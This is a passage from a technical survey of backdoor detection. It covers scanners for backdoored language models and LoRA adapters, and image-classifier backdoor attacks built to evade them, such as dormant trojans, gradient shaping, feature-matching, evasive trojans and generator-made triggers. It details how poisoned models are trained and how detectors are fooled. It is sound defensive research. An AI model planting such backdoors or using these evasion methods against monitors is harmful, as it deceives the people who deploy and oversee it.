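| Base model | Backdoored models | Attention-based scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

All 41 models had the same trigger and the same malicious response, so the result is good evidence that the scanner works across base models and fine-tuning methods, but much weaker evidence that it works on other triggers. The sample of 13 clean models is also small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

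In two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate had almost nothing in common with the planted trigger, yet it activated the backdoor every time. In the five models that the scanner missed, either the search for recurring strings eliminated the trigger or the trigger did not score among the best ten. Some of the strings the scanner returned instead were fragments of the malicious response, which the models had also memorised.

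Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the scanner on a second backdoor, which made models write insecure code, and it flagged five of six models. This case is harder because the output varies. The test also weakens the claim that the defender needs no knowledge of the misbehaviour. The scanner flagged a model when a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of insecure code, which it measured with a program built to find security flaws. A defender who did not suspect insecure code would have had no reason to run that program.

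Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a blog post about the scanner, lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot check a model available only as an online service. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss other kinds, such as triggers a developer added to identify its own model. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

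Independent tests suggest that the scanner's weak point is its reliance on memorisation. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran the released scanner on a publicly available backdoored model, and it ranked the true trigger first. But it extracted nothing from two other models whose backdoors worked every time. Both had been trained with the loss computed only on the response. This doesn't train a model to predict the prompt, which contains the trigger, so the model is unlikely to memorise the trigger. Chat models are commonly fine-tuned this way, and an attacker might use the method without knowing about the scanner.

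*Localize-and-Detect* also tested 18 models that were poisoned to be biased on whole tasks, without an explicit trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, although all 18 leaked fragments of the biased content. These models do not meet this report's definition of a backdoor, but a user relying on the scanner would still have accepted them.

A trigger that is a topic may leak less than one that is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested only the leaking step, with simpler sampling than the full scanner uses.

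### Reading the trigger from the weights

The attention-based scanner has to run a model that the defender does not trust. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, proposes a method that does not run the suspect model. The defender needs the trusted base model it was fine-tuned from and a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same base. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to respond to a particular token, the matrices early in the network should show an unusual change in how they process that token.

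The method subtracts the weights of a trusted reference, built on the same base, from those of the suspect. Call the difference for one matrix ΔW. It then runs the base model to find x_l(k), the vector that layer l typically receives when token k comes in, and calculates

σ_l(k) = average over the layer's input matrices of ‖ ΔW · x_l(k) ‖

This number is large if the difference in weights strongly affects token k. The method handles the layer's attention matrices and its other input matrices separately.

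The raw numbers are almost useless, because every fine-tune of the same base tends to amplify the same tokens. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same quantity for pairs of clean fine-tunes and standardises each token separately:

z_l(k) = ( σ_l(k) − μ(k) ) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score among the clean pairs. Suppose that one token scores 10 in the suspect, but clean models average 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is only 1. Another token scores 3, where clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so its z is 8 and it ranks higher. In a test on three backdoors, the standardised score recovered a trigger token in all three and the raw score in none.

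The method scores each token by its highest z across the early layers, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the top-scoring token. Khilar counts this as a success only if the token is part of the planted trigger. The training data also included decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but came with honest answers, so a method that only detected unusual phrases could return a decoy and fail.

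The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight built on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. They came from separate training runs but contained only six different triggers. Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing than a test on triggers used to develop the method. However, experiments with the two GPT-2 triggers influenced the choice of layers, so that part of the test was not fully independent.

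Recovering a single token can be enough to block the attack. In six of the development models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt cut the ASR from 100% to an average of 5% without reducing clean accuracy. Another epoch of fine-tuning on clean data, which a defender might try first, left the ASR at 99% in a larger set of development models.

The same scores can indicate whether a model has a backdoor. The defender compares the highest z in the suspect model with the highest that clean models produce. This test flagged every backdoored model, but it also flagged two of six clean ones because their trainer had used a lower learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms.

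The evidence comes from a single-author preprint that tested one synthetic task, in which the backdoor made the model agree with users' wrong answers about capital cities. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, which is a high poisoning rate, and none of the main tests used a model above half a billion parameters. Khilar tried a 1.5-billion-parameter model only with the raw score, which ranked the trigger's token in the hundreds. Fine-tuning left the table that turns tokens into vectors unchanged, which made the test harder in one respect because earlier methods look for triggers in that table.

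The method also does not find the mechanism behind the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. The score detects a trace of the training, and an attacker who knows the formula can suppress that trace enough to hide the trigger without weakening the backdoor.

### Probing LoRA adapters

Many people who customise a language model share only an adapter, a small set of extra weights for use with a standard base model. LoRA is the usual method for making one. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied adapters that classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The backdoor made the adapter label a hijacking attempt as harmless. Scanning such an adapter is more like scanning an image classifier than a chatbot, because the defender knows the adapter's task and there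 are only two labels.

Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a backdoor that worked every time, while clean accuracy stayed at about 95%. The trigger was a citation of one document from a numbered series of internet standards. Citations of other documents in that series had an average attack success rate of 96%, but citations in the same format from other standards bodies averaged only 17%. The adapter had learned to respond to the name of the series, so a defender who tested citations in general could easily have missed the backdoor.

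Lelle's detector puts a fixed set of phrases in front of prompts and records how often each one makes the adapter give the wrong answer. It combines the average across phrases with a second statistic that detects backdoors activated by only a few of them. On 34 adapters, the AUC was 1.000 when some phrases shared tokens with the trigger. When none did, the AUC fell to about 0.92, and the detector caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms.

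The detector still works fairly well without any overlap, but this depends on how widely the backdoor has spread to other phrases. For a second trigger, made of ordinary English words, the backdoor did not respond to any of the other categories of phrase, and the statistic for narrow backdoors failed completely. The base model also affects which part of a trigger the backdoor responds to. A Llama adapter trained on the first trigger responded to the trigger's common first word instead of the name of the series. A defender therefore has to guess both what an unknown trigger might be and which part of it the model has learned.

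Lelle also tested a detector that uses only the adapter's weights and so does not depend on the choice of phrases. It measures how much the adapter's modules differ in the size of their weight changes. Its AUC was 1.000 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 0.65 on a seven-billion-parameter one, where random variation between training runs affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. The phrase-based detector worked on the larger model with the same threshold. Khilar's statistic compares individual tokens and might not get worse in the same way, but nobody has tested it at that size.

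## Attacks that break an assumption of the scanner

Neural Cleanse flags a model when a small pattern moves every image into one class and the other classes need much larger patterns. An attacker who knows this can use many target classes, deliver the model with the backdoor switched off, or make the pattern too hard for gradient descent to find. Scanners that examine a network's features or weights rely on other assumptions, and attackers have targeted those too. The next section covers attacks that replace the fixed pattern with a trained generator, which makes a new trigger for each image.

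### Many target classes

In an all-to-all backdoor, the trigger makes the model classify each input as the class after its true one. Gu and colleagues planted one in a digit classifier in the original BadNets work, so that a triggered 3 is classified as a 4 and a triggered 9 as a 0.

An all-to-all backdoor causes two problems for Neural Cleanse. For each suspected class, the scanner looks for a single pattern that makes the model assign all images to that class, but the planted trigger moves only one class in ten to any given target. The trigger is therefore a poor solution for every class, and the search will probably return a larger pattern. Even if the search returned small masks, it would return them for all ten classes, and the anomaly index can detect outliers only when there are few of them.

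The slower search over pairs of classes should make the backdoor stand out again. A ten-class model has 90 ordered pairs of a source class and a target class, and the trigger works for ten of them, so small masks would be a minority. The result would be less clear, though, because some pairs need only a small change even without a backdoor, such as turning a 4 into a 9.

An attacker can also give each class its own trigger. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents TrojanNet, which can plant backdoors for thousands of classes at once, and reports that the leading detection methods of the time missed it. But the attack includes training meant to prevent detection, so the result does not show how much the number of classes helped it evade detection.

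Scanners work better when only a few classes are targets. In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted four backdoors in one digit classifier, and their scanner identified 86% of the target classes. In a face-recognition network with 83 classes and four kinds of trigger, it identified 89%. Most classes in the face network were clean and could serve as a baseline for comparison, whereas an all-to-all backdoor targets every class and would leave no baseline.

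### A backdoor that is inactive during the scan

Trigger inversion can only find a trigger that works when the defender runs the search. Fu, Kiourti and Li (2022), in *Dormant Neural Trojans*, exploit this by training a model whose backdoor stays inactive until the attacker makes a small, secret change to the weights. If θ stands for the delivered weights and δ for the secret change, the training has four aims:

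- with weights θ, the model classifies clean images correctly;
- with weights θ, it also classifies triggered images correctly;
- with weights θ + δ, it still classifies clean images correctly;
- with weights θ + δ, it puts triggered images in the target class.

In the version tested against scanners, δ changes one weight in a digit classifier and five weights in larger networks. On CIFAR-10, before the change, the delivered model classified 8.7% of triggered images as the target class, close to the 10.9% for a normally trained model. After the change, it classified 98.4% of them as the target class. Its clean accuracy was 77.4% before the change and 76.8% after it, compared with 78.7% for the normal model.

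Fu and colleagues then trained 50 digit classifiers of each kind and scanned them. Neural Cleanse caught every BadNets model and flagged no clean one, but it missed 90% of the models with dormant backdoors. It named the correct target class in the other five, so the training may leave a faint trace, but five models is a small sample. TABOR, another scanner based on trigger inversion, missed 86% of the models with dormant backdoors.

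The scanners' failure is unsurprising, since the delivered model has no working trigger to find. But the attack works only if someone later alters the weights of the running copy. An attacker with that access could also try to install a backdoor in a clean model, as some published attacks do by flipping bits in memory. Preparing the model before delivery lets the attacker plan the change and limit it to a few weights.

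A defender can check that the running weights still match the ones that passed the scan. Scanning the running model again might also work. Fu and colleagues note that the last two training aims resemble ordinary backdoor training, so the activated model should be about as easy to detect as a BadNets model. However, they report no scans of activated models.

### Why gradient descent finds most triggers

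*Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) argues that trigger inversion works so well because a backdoored model usually responds to many near-copies of its trigger, and a search needs to find only one. Qiao and colleagues had already found such near-copies for nine-pixel patterns.

They measure this looseness with the trigger effective radius. For a triggered image x′, it is the size of the smallest change ε, confined to the trigger's pixels, that alters the model's answer:

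r(x′) = min ‖ε‖ such that the class of f(x′ + ε) differs from the class of f(x′)

Averaging this over many images gives the radius for the whole model. A larger radius means that the model's output changes more slowly around triggered images. Zhu and colleagues call this speed the change rate.

They measured the radius for ten published attacks on CIFAR-10 and compared it with the AUC of Neural Cleanse. Attacks with a larger radius were generally easier to detect, and the radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in AUC (r² = 0.60). The attacks also differ in other ways, so this correlation alone does not prove that the radius is the cause.

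A one-dimensional search shows why the radius should matter. Suppose that each candidate trigger is a single number between 0 and 1, and that the loss is 1 everywhere except in a V-shaped valley that reaches 0 at the planted trigger. Gradient descent can find the trigger only if it starts inside the valley, because the loss is flat everywhere else. If the valley extends 0.1 to either side of the trigger, a random starting point has a one in five chance of landing in it. If the valley extends only 0.01 to either side, the chance is one in 50.

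The narrow valley is also ten times as steep, with a slope of 100 instead of 10. Gradient descent moves by the slope multiplied by a step size. If the step size is 0.001, it moves 0.01 at a time in the wide valley and settles near the bottom, but in the narrow valley it moves 0.1 and jumps out the other side. To stay inside, it would need a step size about ten times smaller, and the search would still need many more starting points to land there.

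Real triggers have more than one dimension, which makes the search even harder. Halving the range of values that work for each pixel in a nine-pixel trigger shrinks the region of working triggers by a factor of 2⁹, or 512.

### Narrowing the response to a trigger

Gradient shaping, or GRASP, makes the model respond to a narrower range of patterns. The attacker starts with ordinary poisoned images, which train the model to associate the trigger with the target class, and adds images that carry imperfect copies of the trigger but keep their correct labels. These extra images train the model to ignore patterns that only resemble the trigger. The attacker needs only to poison the training data and can combine GRASP with triggers from other attacks.

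The abstract describes GRASP as reducing the change rate, but the analysis and the rest of the paper show that it raises the change rate and reduces the radius.

A backdoor that ignores nearby imperfect triggers needs a steeper change in the model's score. Let x be a clean image, x′ the same image with the trigger, and x* the image with an imperfect trigger. The score for the target class must rise from about 0 at x to about 1 at x′, so somewhere between them its slope is at least 1/‖x′ − x‖. If the score must also be about 0 at x*, the slope between x* and x′ must reach at least 1/‖x′ − x*‖. If these distances are 3 and 0.3, the minimum slope rises from 0.33 to 3.3.

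Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this using the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change near a point. If the imperfections are small enough compared with the distance between the clean and triggered images, training with GRASP gives the model a larger constant than training with the same attack alone. The proof covers a single image that the model classifies correctly in all three forms. It does not give the radius, which they say is hard to derive.

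Two further theorems link the radius to the success of the search. The first covers functions of one variable made of straight pieces, like the valley above, and shows that gradient descent is more likely to end at the optimum when the region around it is larger. The second allows many variables but assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which gradient descent cannot get stuck at an inferior solution. Tao and colleagues found that real trigger searches do get stuck, so this theorem mainly concerns the speed of the search. The case for GRASP therefore depends on the experiments.

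Zhu and colleagues applied GRASP to seven existing attacks and ran four scanners on the results. The table shows the AUC on CIFAR-10 for four of these attacks, before and after GRASP. Latent is a clean-label attack, DEFEAT uses a trigger that people cannot see, and Adaptive-Blend keeps the network's features for triggered images close to those for clean images.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | K-Arm | Search by Tao and colleagues |
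|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.799 → 0.547 | 0.840 → 0.561 | 0.853 → 0.601 | 0.918 → 0.802 |
| Latent | 0.792 → 0.525 | 0.771 → 0.545 | 0.788 → 0.598 | 0.879 → 0.760 |
| DEFEAT | 0.652 → 0.588 | 0.632 → 0.599 | 0.778 → 0.716 | 0.696 → 0.614 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.671 → 0.542 | 0.665 → 0.563 | 0.682 → 0.572 | 0.769 → 0.628 |

GRASP reduced Neural Cleanse's detection to near chance on all four attacks. The improved search by Tao and colleagues did better, with an AUC of 0.80 on BadNets after GRASP. Zhu and colleagues overstate their results when they say that none of the four scanners could capture any trigger.

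GRASP weakened repair more than detection. Making the model unlearn the trigger that TABOR reconstructed changed the ASR of an ordinary BadNets trigger by 97.5 percentage points, but with GRASP the ASR changed by only 1.5 points. The reconstructed masks overlapped with the planted ones by less than 20%. The reconstructed triggers often worked on clean models too, so the search had apparently found natural weaknesses in the model instead of the backdoor.

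In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the scanners did surprisingly badly even without GRASP. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of only 0.80 on plain BadNets models, whereas in the tests by Xu and colleagues it flagged all 20 BadNets models and none of the clean ones. The two sets of tests used different architectures, and Zhu and colleagues ran every scanner with its default settings, which may not have suited their models.

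The number of models is also unclear. The published figures are for one architecture, and the paper describes only two clean and two backdoored models for each data set and architecture. Comparing each clean model with each backdoored one gives four pairs, which can't produce an AUC of 0.547, so the figures must come from repeated runs or from more models than the paper describes.

Zhu and colleagues tried to improve Neural Cleanse's detection by changing its optimiser and using much smaller steps than usual, but the AUC stayed at around 0.55 even with the smallest step. This suggests that overshooting is not the only problem. However, finding a narrow valley also requires more starting points, which the experiment did not vary.

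An attacker can narrow the response only so far. If small disturbances affect the trigger more than they affect the real content of the image, a defender can add a little noise to every input, which stops the trigger from working but leaves clean predictions unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an ordinary BadNets trigger tolerates far more noise than the main task does, so an attacker has room to narrow the response before reaching this limit.

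A narrow trigger worked about as well as an ordinary one when images were compressed or their brightness was changed. Under the strongest JPEG compression tested, the ASR was 42.5% with GRASP and 39.2% without it. Under the strongest brightness change, it was 69.2% with GRASP and 74.6% without it. The model seems to have become more sensitive to random noise on the trigger, but not much more sensitive to these other changes. A search that used such changes might therefore still find the trigger, though this is speculation.

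### Making triggered images look clean inside the network

Some defences look for differences between clean and triggered images in the network's features. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, train the model to remove these differences. They add a discriminator, a second network that receives the features and tries to tell whether the image had a trigger. The main model learns to classify images as the attacker wants while making the discriminator fail. Its objective is to minimise

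ℓ( f(x), y ) − λ · ℓ_D( D(H(x)), B(x) )

Here y is the label the attacker wants, H(x) is the set of features, D is the discriminator, and B(x) is 1 for triggered images and 0 for clean ones. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the discriminator's loss, and its minus sign means the model is trained to increase it, while the discriminator is trained at the same time to reduce it. If the training succeeds, triggered and clean images have nearly the same distribution of features, so any defence that relies on the difference has little to detect.

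Tan and Shokri tested the attack against two defences in which the defender removes suspicious examples from the training data and then trains a new model. The table gives the new model's ASR as a range over two architectures and two data sets.

| Defence | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor with matched features |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, which removes outliers | 0.0–1.5% | 89.9–97.3% |
| Activation clustering, which removes one of two groups | 0.0–1.9% | 74.3–96.2% |

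The spectral signatures defense left at most 2.4% of the poisoned examples in the training data when the backdoor was ordinary, but between 47% and 69% when the features were matched.

The test gives the attacker one advantage, because the defences calculated the features with the attacker's own model, which had been trained to hide the difference. A defender with the training data could instead train a separate model on it and take the features from that model. The attacker's extra objective would then not directly affect the features, and the trigger was an ordinary white square, which these defences had handled well.

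The experiment also does not show that matched features defeat trigger inversion. Tan and Shokri tested the pruning method from Neural Cleanse, which removes the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger. On one CIFAR-10 model, pruning could remove the backdoor only by reducing accuracy to 20%. But they assumed a perfect reconstruction and gave the defence the real trigger, so they never tested whether the scanner would have flagged the model. A search over pixels might well have found the small square, since matching the features does not make the trigger larger. Scanners that search among features, such as BTI-DBF and BAN, are more likely to be affected.

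### Making a backdoored model resemble a clean one

A detector evaluates whole models, so an attacker can try to keep the backdoored model close to clean ones. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers of a 2022 NeurIPS competition did this with "evasive trojans". They started from a clean network and trained the backdoor into it, with penalties that kept it similar to clean networks. They also trained it to respond specifically to the chosen trigger, which is also an aim of GRASP.

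One part of the competition asked entrants to improve on this attack. Each team submitted 200 backdoored digit classifiers with an ASR above 97%. The organisers ran three detectors on them and scored the team by the highest AUC among the three. One detector, MNTD, learned from the submitted models, so it could adapt to them. The highest AUC was 0.941 for standard backdoors, 0.739 for the organisers' evasive ones and 0.493 for the winning entry.

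This scoring method would count an AUC far below 0.5 in the attacker's favour, even though a defender could reverse the scores to get a useful detector. The winning result therefore shows that none of the three detectors beat chance with its original scores, but it does not rule out that one would have done so with its scores reversed.

For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them with backdoors, using the method of the second-placed team, which had scored 0.526. Entrants then competed to detect the backdoors.

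| Detector in the final round | AUC |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.603 |
| MNTD | 0.498 |
| ABS | 0.490 |
| Two best entries | 1.000 |
| Third-best entry | 0.997 |

The attack had defeated the existing detectors but left traces that new ones could find. The competition's main detection task, which tested the organisers' own evasive backdoors in models trained on four image data sets, had a similar result. The best existing method had an AUC of 0.737, and the best entry reached 0.9998.

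Entrants detected these models much better than they reconstructed the triggers. In a separate task, the winner named the correct target class for 98.6% of backdoored models. But in the trigger location task, the best overlap between the predicted and real areas was only 28.4%. An attack that prevents inversion may therefore still fail against a detector that doesn't need the trigger.

It can be hard for an attacker to know which traces to remove. For example, *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) found that the backdoored competition models it examined did not have larger weights than the clean ones, even though reacting strongly to a small trigger might seem to require them.

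These near-perfect scores come from favourable conditions. The detection task supplied labelled clean and backdoored networks for training. A company that downloads one model from a stranger has no such collection, and the attacker may have used a new method.

### Isolate Trigger and other replies

Scanner designers have responded by dropping assumptions. Wang, Mei and colleagues observed that earlier inversion methods, which are designed to find a fixed pattern of pixels, miss triggers such as a change in an image's style. Their scanner, FeatureRE, searches for the trigger using constraints on the network's features. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues still saw a shortage of scanners that work well without assumptions about the attack.

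Isolate Trigger targets backdoors whose triggers are large, numerous or mixed with the natural content of the image. Sun and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse often fails on faces because it reconstructs the target person's face instead of the trigger. Adding that face to an image also makes the model assign the image to that person's class, and the search can't distinguish this from the effect of a backdoor.

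The scanner works in two stages. The first, called Steps, moves each image away from its own class without choosing a new class for it. In a backdoored model, many images should quickly end up in the target class. The scanner counts these changes and uses clustering to pick out suspicious pairs of classes. It does not repeat the search for every possible target, so it took 0.53 seconds per image on the face network, compared with 250 for Neural Cleanse.

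The second stage tries to separate the trigger from natural features. The defender trains a clean model f_s on a small set of clean images and compares it with the suspect model f. For each small change that turns an image x into x_i, the scanner calculates

E_i = ‖ f(x) − f(x_i) ‖ − ‖ f_s(x) − f_s(x_i) ‖

A change to a natural feature, such as the eyes, should affect both models, so the two terms mostly cancel. A change to the region the trigger occupies should affect mainly the suspect model. The scanner searches for the trigger only where E_i falls in a middle range. This stage takes 541 seconds per image on the face network, so the scanner applies it only to classes that the first stage found suspicious.

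The table shows the share of target classes that each scanner found. GangSweep is an older scanner that uses a generative network. The sine-wave trigger covers the whole image with stripes, CASSOCK places its trigger over natural features, and HCB uses a natural feature, in this case a smile, as its trigger.

| Trigger | Data | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse | Isolate Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | Digits | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
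| BadNets patch | Traffic signs | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Two patches | Digits | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Sine wave | Digits | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Sine wave | Traffic signs | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| CASSOCK | Faces | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| HCB | Faces | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The new scanner improves on Neural Cleanse most clearly with the sine wave, which breaks the assumption that the trigger is small. On traffic signs, though, GangSweep did almost as well as the new scanner. In the CASSOCK test, Neural Cleanse found 95% of the target classes, so the attack hardly evaded it there.

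These figures are for individual classes, but a buyer needs to know whether the model as a whole has a backdoor. When Sun and colleagues ran their scanner on clean models, it found patterns that moved 74% to 90% of images into one class. They treat these patterns as natural backdoors that the defender should repair, but they don't report a false-alarm rate for clean models.

Sun and colleagues suggest that attackers may be unable to evade their scanner, Isolate Trigger, because every backdoor must have a trigger. A dormant backdoor is a counterexample, since its trigger does not work during the scan. GRASP might also interfere with the scan, because Isolate Trigger still uses gradients to generate its patterns. Sun and colleagues did not test either of these attacks or one that matches features, and they did not design an attack against their own scanner.

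### How thoroughly each side has tested the other

Tan and Shokri (2019) criticised defences for implicitly assuming that the attacker did not know about them. *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, 2024) made the same criticism of detectors that examine a model's outputs, and studied attackers who retrain the model to evade them. Detection rates can fall sharply when attackers adapt. For example, GRASP reduced K-Arm's AUC on BadNets from 0.85 to 0.60 without changing the trigger.

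Conversely, attack papers often show that a new attack evades existing defences without giving defenders a chance to respond.

| Attack | Defences it faced | How far the defenders adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant backdoors | Three scanners | Not at all, and no scan after the weights changed |
| Gradient shaping | Four scanners using inversion and five methods that examine features or weights | Default settings, except for new optimisers and step sizes in Neural Cleanse |
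| Matched features | Two data filters and one pruning method | Not at all, and the filters used the attacker's model |
| Evasive trojans | Three detectors, then an open competition | MNTD learned from the attacker's models, and entrants could build new detectors |

Testing against more defences does not necessarily make a test stronger, because the defences may share a weakness. The four inversion scanners in the GRASP experiments all use gradient descent, so a single weakness can affect them all. Zhu and colleagues also tested other kinds of defence, and GRASP made backdoors no easier for those defences to detect. But they chose attacks that those defences already detected poorly. MNTD, for example, had an AUC of 0.69 on DEFEAT before GRASP and 0.66 after it.

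Comparisons in defence papers need the same scrutiny. In Sun and colleagues' tests, MESA found only 38% of the target classes in digit classifiers with a BadNets patch. Qiao and colleagues had found detection easy with MESA, but they had given it the trigger's approximate size and tested only nine-pixel patterns. The low score may reflect the use of MESA outside those conditions more than the quality of the new scanner.

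Only the evasive trojans faced defenders who could build a new detector after seeing the attack, and those defenders won almost completely. I therefore give more weight to the final round of that competition than to the evasion rates of the other three attacks. But the competition ended before the attackers could train new models against the winning detectors.

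## Triggers produced by a trained generator

A trigger generator is a trained model that takes a clean input and returns a copy with a trigger made for that input. A fixed patch adds the same pixels to every photograph, whereas a generator applies the same rule to every photograph but produces different pixels for each one.

Neural Cleanse cannot represent a trigger that changes with the image, because it searches for one mask and one pattern that move nearly all images into the same class. Suppose a generator slightly brightens the corner of dark photographs and slightly darkens the corner of bright ones, and the backdoored model responds to both changes. Since no single faint pattern can make both changes, a search that must move 99% of the images will return a stronger pattern, perhaps one that resembles the target class. The clean classes also need patterns of about that size, so the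 target class no longer stands out.

Generated triggers are less convenient for the attacker than a sticker, which anyone can put on a stop sign. The generator has to process each input before the model receives it, so the attacker usually needs access to the file or the data stream.

A trained generator does not necessarily produce varied triggers. Training tends to push it towards whatever output scores best on its objective, which may be the same trigger for every input, or adversarial noise that would work without any backdoor. Much of the design of these attacks is aimed at preventing such outcomes.

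### Learning the trigger and the backdoor together

The general objective comes from *LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021), which assumes that the attacker controls the training of an image classifier. The generator adds a small change g(x) to each image x, so the triggered image is T(x) = x + g(x). If f is the classifier, y the correct label, y_t the target class and ℓ the classification loss, then

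- the classifier minimises α · ℓ( f(x), y ) + β · ℓ( f(T(x)), y_t );
- the generator minimises ℓ( f(T(x)), y_t ) without changing any pixel by more than ε.

In the training loss, the term weighted by α preserves clean accuracy and the term weighted by β raises the attack success rate (ASR), while the limit ε keeps the change to the input hard to see. The generator and classifier are both trained to make triggered inputs register as the target class, but each new version of the trigger shifts the classifier's boundaries and can lower its clean accuracy. Training can stall if both models change at every step. Doan and colleagues therefore alternated between training the two, then froze the generator and continued training the classifier to recover its accuracy.

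LIRA reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 100% on four image data sets, with clean accuracy at least as high as WaNet's. An all-to-all version, which makes the model output the class after the true one, reached only 59% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. This version works only if the model can recognise the true class, and the model's clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was only 58%.

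Doan and colleagues also showed 40 people a mixture of clean and triggered traffic signs, after explaining how the attack worked. The participants misjudged 50.4% of the images in the LIRA test, compared with 28.0% for WaNet and 7.4% for a visible patch. In the LIRA test, they called about 60% of the images genuine whether or not there was a trigger, so they were guessing.

The limit on the change was 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so saving the image might damage the trigger through rounding. The main experiments do not test this.

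Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoors in the LIRA models. Its anomaly index stayed below the detection threshold of 2 on all four data sets, and on two of them it was lower than for a clean model. The run-time check STRIP also failed, because it overlays other images on the input, and a trigger fitted to the original image does not work on the blended one.

These results do not establish that varying the trigger between images caused the failures. LIRA's trigger is also very faint and covers the whole image, and Neural Cleanse did no better than chance on the faint triggers in the CLIP experiments. LIRA's objective also does not reward making the trigger differ from one image to another.

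### Poisoning a model that someone else trains

For an attacker who can only poison data, the best trigger depends on the victim's model, but the victim trains that model on data that already contain the trigger. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this circular dependence by training a surrogate classifier to use in place of the victim's. The surrogate learns from data poisoned with the generator's current triggers, and the generator then adjusts its triggers to work better on the surrogate. COMBAT is a clean-label attack, so the attacker alters only images of the target class.

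On CIFAR-10, poisoning 5% of the training set (half of the target class) gave an ASR of 97.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. With only 25 poisoned images and a stronger trigger, the ASR was still 72.3%, compared with 47.9% for Narcissus. The surrogate does not need the same architecture as the victim. In eight of nine tests with a different architecture, the ASR stayed above 80%. The exception was a transformer trained on a small data set, where the ASR was 23.1%.

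Initially, the generator's triggers worked on 94.7% of images when the victim model was trained on poisoned data, but also on 91.3% when it was trained on clean data. The triggers were mostly ordinary adversarial noise, and the poisoning hardly mattered. Huynh and colleagues therefore added a penalty for triggers that fool a clean classifier. The attack success rate was then 97.7% with poisoning and 6.6% without it, which showed that the triggers now depended on the backdoor.

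The generator's objective can also include terms aimed at a particular defence. One detector, which looks for high-frequency noise in training images, at first caught every poisoned image. After Huynh and colleagues restricted the generator to smoother changes, the detector caught between 16% and 34% of poisoned images, depending on the data set.

Neural Cleanse flagged none of the three backdoored models, which had anomaly indices from 1.49 to 1.63. But the matching clean models had indices from 1.12 to 1.25, so a lower threshold would have separated the two groups. Six models are too few to show that such a threshold would work elsewhere, but the gap weakens the evidence that the backdoors evade detection.

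### Triggers already present in the data

Some attackers cannot change the training images. A person paid to label images, for example, can only give some of them false labels. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind BAN, present an attack for this case, called GCB, in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*.

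Such an attacker needs a trigger that some of the training images already contain, such as a particular background colour. The generator's task is to find a suitable one. It learns to produce two versions of an image, with and without some feature, under three constraints:

- a discriminator compares the output with real images, so the feature has to be one that occurs in the data;
- a second network has to tell the two versions apart, so the feature has to be easy for a victim to learn;
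- both the generator and the discriminator receive the correct class label, which discourages features that the classifier needs for its normal task.

The attacker then gives the target label to the training images in which the feature is strongest. Once the victim's model is in use, the generator can add the feature to any image.

Earlier attacks of this kind lowered clean accuracy noticeably. If the attacker relabels the 5% of training images that have a certain feature, about 5% of clean test images will have it too, and the model will misclassify many of them. The attacker can avoid this only with a trigger that the victim model learns from very few examples. GCB had an ASR of at least 90% on most of the data sets while lowering clean accuracy by no more than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, relabelling 0.1% of the images gave an ASR of 98.5%. Relabelling the same share of CIFAR-100,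 which has a tenth as many images per class, gave an ASR of only 45.9%.

Removing the discriminator reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 9% at a poisoning rate of 1%. The generator had learned the same shortcut as COMBAT's, producing adversarial noise that fooled the second network. No real image contained that noise, so the victim model could not learn it from the false labels.

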